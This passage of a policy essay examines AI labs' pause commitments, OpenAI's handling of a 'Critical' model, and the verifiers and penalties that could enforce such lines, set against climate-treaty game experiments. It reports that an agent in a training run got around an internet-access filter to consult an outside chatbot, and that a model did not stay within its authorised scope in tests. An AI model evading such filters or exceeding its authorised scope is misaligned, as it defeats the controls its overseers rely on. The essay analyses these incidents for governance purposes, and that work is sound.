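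Delegates settled 36 other items, including rules for discussing climate finance. But according to Chatterjee and Kung, they could not agree on the programme for cutting emissions, on guidance for national pledges, or on how the convention takes decisions. Decisions need consensus, and the collapse has increased calls to change this.

The limit is still in the treaty, and the quarrel in Antalya was about fossil fuels, trade and money. That makes the whole record hard to explain by uncertainty about the threshold alone. In the 2012 experiment the fair share was obvious, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that at least half of the players who knew the threshold bought exactly 15 chips. Countries have no such obvious share. Even if scientists could determine Greenland's threshold to a tenth of a degree, governments would still have to agree on how much of the cost Saudi Arabia, Germany and Ghana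 should each bear.

### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew that commitment. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

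The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that test results on whether models were dangerous were too unclear to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements on its own. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do.

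Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and controlling risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for one company acting alone, but if its rivals all reason the same way, no company stops. A pause that applies only to a company with a clear lead also depends on that company's own estimate of how far ahead it is, and it no longer applies when the race is close, which is when mistakes are most likely.

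In the same week, Anthropic held to its line on autonomous weapons in the dispute with the Pentagon, without any agreement from its rivals. The losses from keeping that line were large but limited, whereas a company that pauses development could lose its place in the industry.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At High, the company needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it also needs them during development. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so the halt ends when OpenAI has decided what protection is adequate. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says publicly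 that it is doing so.

OpenAI set out much of what followed in *Path to Astra* (2026), and press reports fill in the rest:

- On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold.
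- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.
- On 3 September it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow.

OpenAI stopped work, and it kept some restrictions after the release. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If the company had specified its safeguards by 28 August, it followed its own written rules. But the formal label came after the pause, two days before the release began. No federal rule required outside approval for the restart or the release, because the executive order President Trump signed in June rules out mandatory licensing.

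The broadest pause followed an accident. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident of additional safeguards. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

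The August pauses are harder to attribute, because they came soon after both the attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra. They are still some evidence that a line set in advance can slow a company down. But most of what OpenAI did in these two months followed visible failures, and a capability line is supposed to take effect before failures occur.

### Verifiers, penalties and rivals

A line can hold even when the threshold is uncertain if people add a penalty of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In the four-country game with the widest range, a country saves 1.9 by dropping out, so a trade penalty of 2 would remove the gain.

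Deterrence also depends on detecting breaches. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the penalty has to be 8 to deter equally well. Rivals have to take part too, because a country will accept such a treaty only if it expects enough others to accept it. Barrett and Dannenberg's other example, a treaty on oil pollution from tankers, addressed this problem with technical standards that became more attractive as more countries adopted them.

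The table applies these conditions to the main AI texts and policies.

| Text or policy | Outside verifier | Stated consequence | Agreement by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | Not required | No development or deployment if risks exceed the company's thresholds | 20 companies, including American and Chinese ones |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | METR, by invitation | Pause only with a significant lead | No |
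| OpenAI's framework | Not required | Halt until safeguards are specified | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | All developers that sell in the EU |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government access for up to 30 days before release, voluntary | None | Open to American developers |
| Call for Control | Asks for independent evaluators | A meeting of states | Neither the United States nor China |
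| Statement on self-improvement | Asks for independent experts | Left to governments | No governments signed |
| Paris Call | Where "appropriate and proportionate" | None | Ten companies, without Google or Meta |

Only the EU's rules are in force and backed by both a verifier and a penalty. But companies choose their own risk tiers, so the Commission would often be enforcing a threshold the developer set. The Seoul commitments have the strongest consequence on paper and cover the most rival developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed them, but the commitments provide no penalty for a company that later weakens its policy.

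METR acted as a verifier at Anthropic but had no power to impose penalties. It could publish its finding that the company's pace had roughly doubled, which is one of Anthropic's own lines, but it could not order anyone to slow down.

A penalty on AI developers could work much like the ozone treaty's trade rules. Governments could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries or companies that reject inspection, or bar those countries' and companies' products from their markets. This would work against a developer that needs foreign chips or customers. It would work less well against the United States, which designs most of the chips, so the two governments whose developers hold about 90% of the largest machines would have to agree to it.

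The United States and China are currently building separate institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. The United States has gathered 24 signatories, including itself, for its own initiative on chips and supply chains. Both countries belong to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet again after that.
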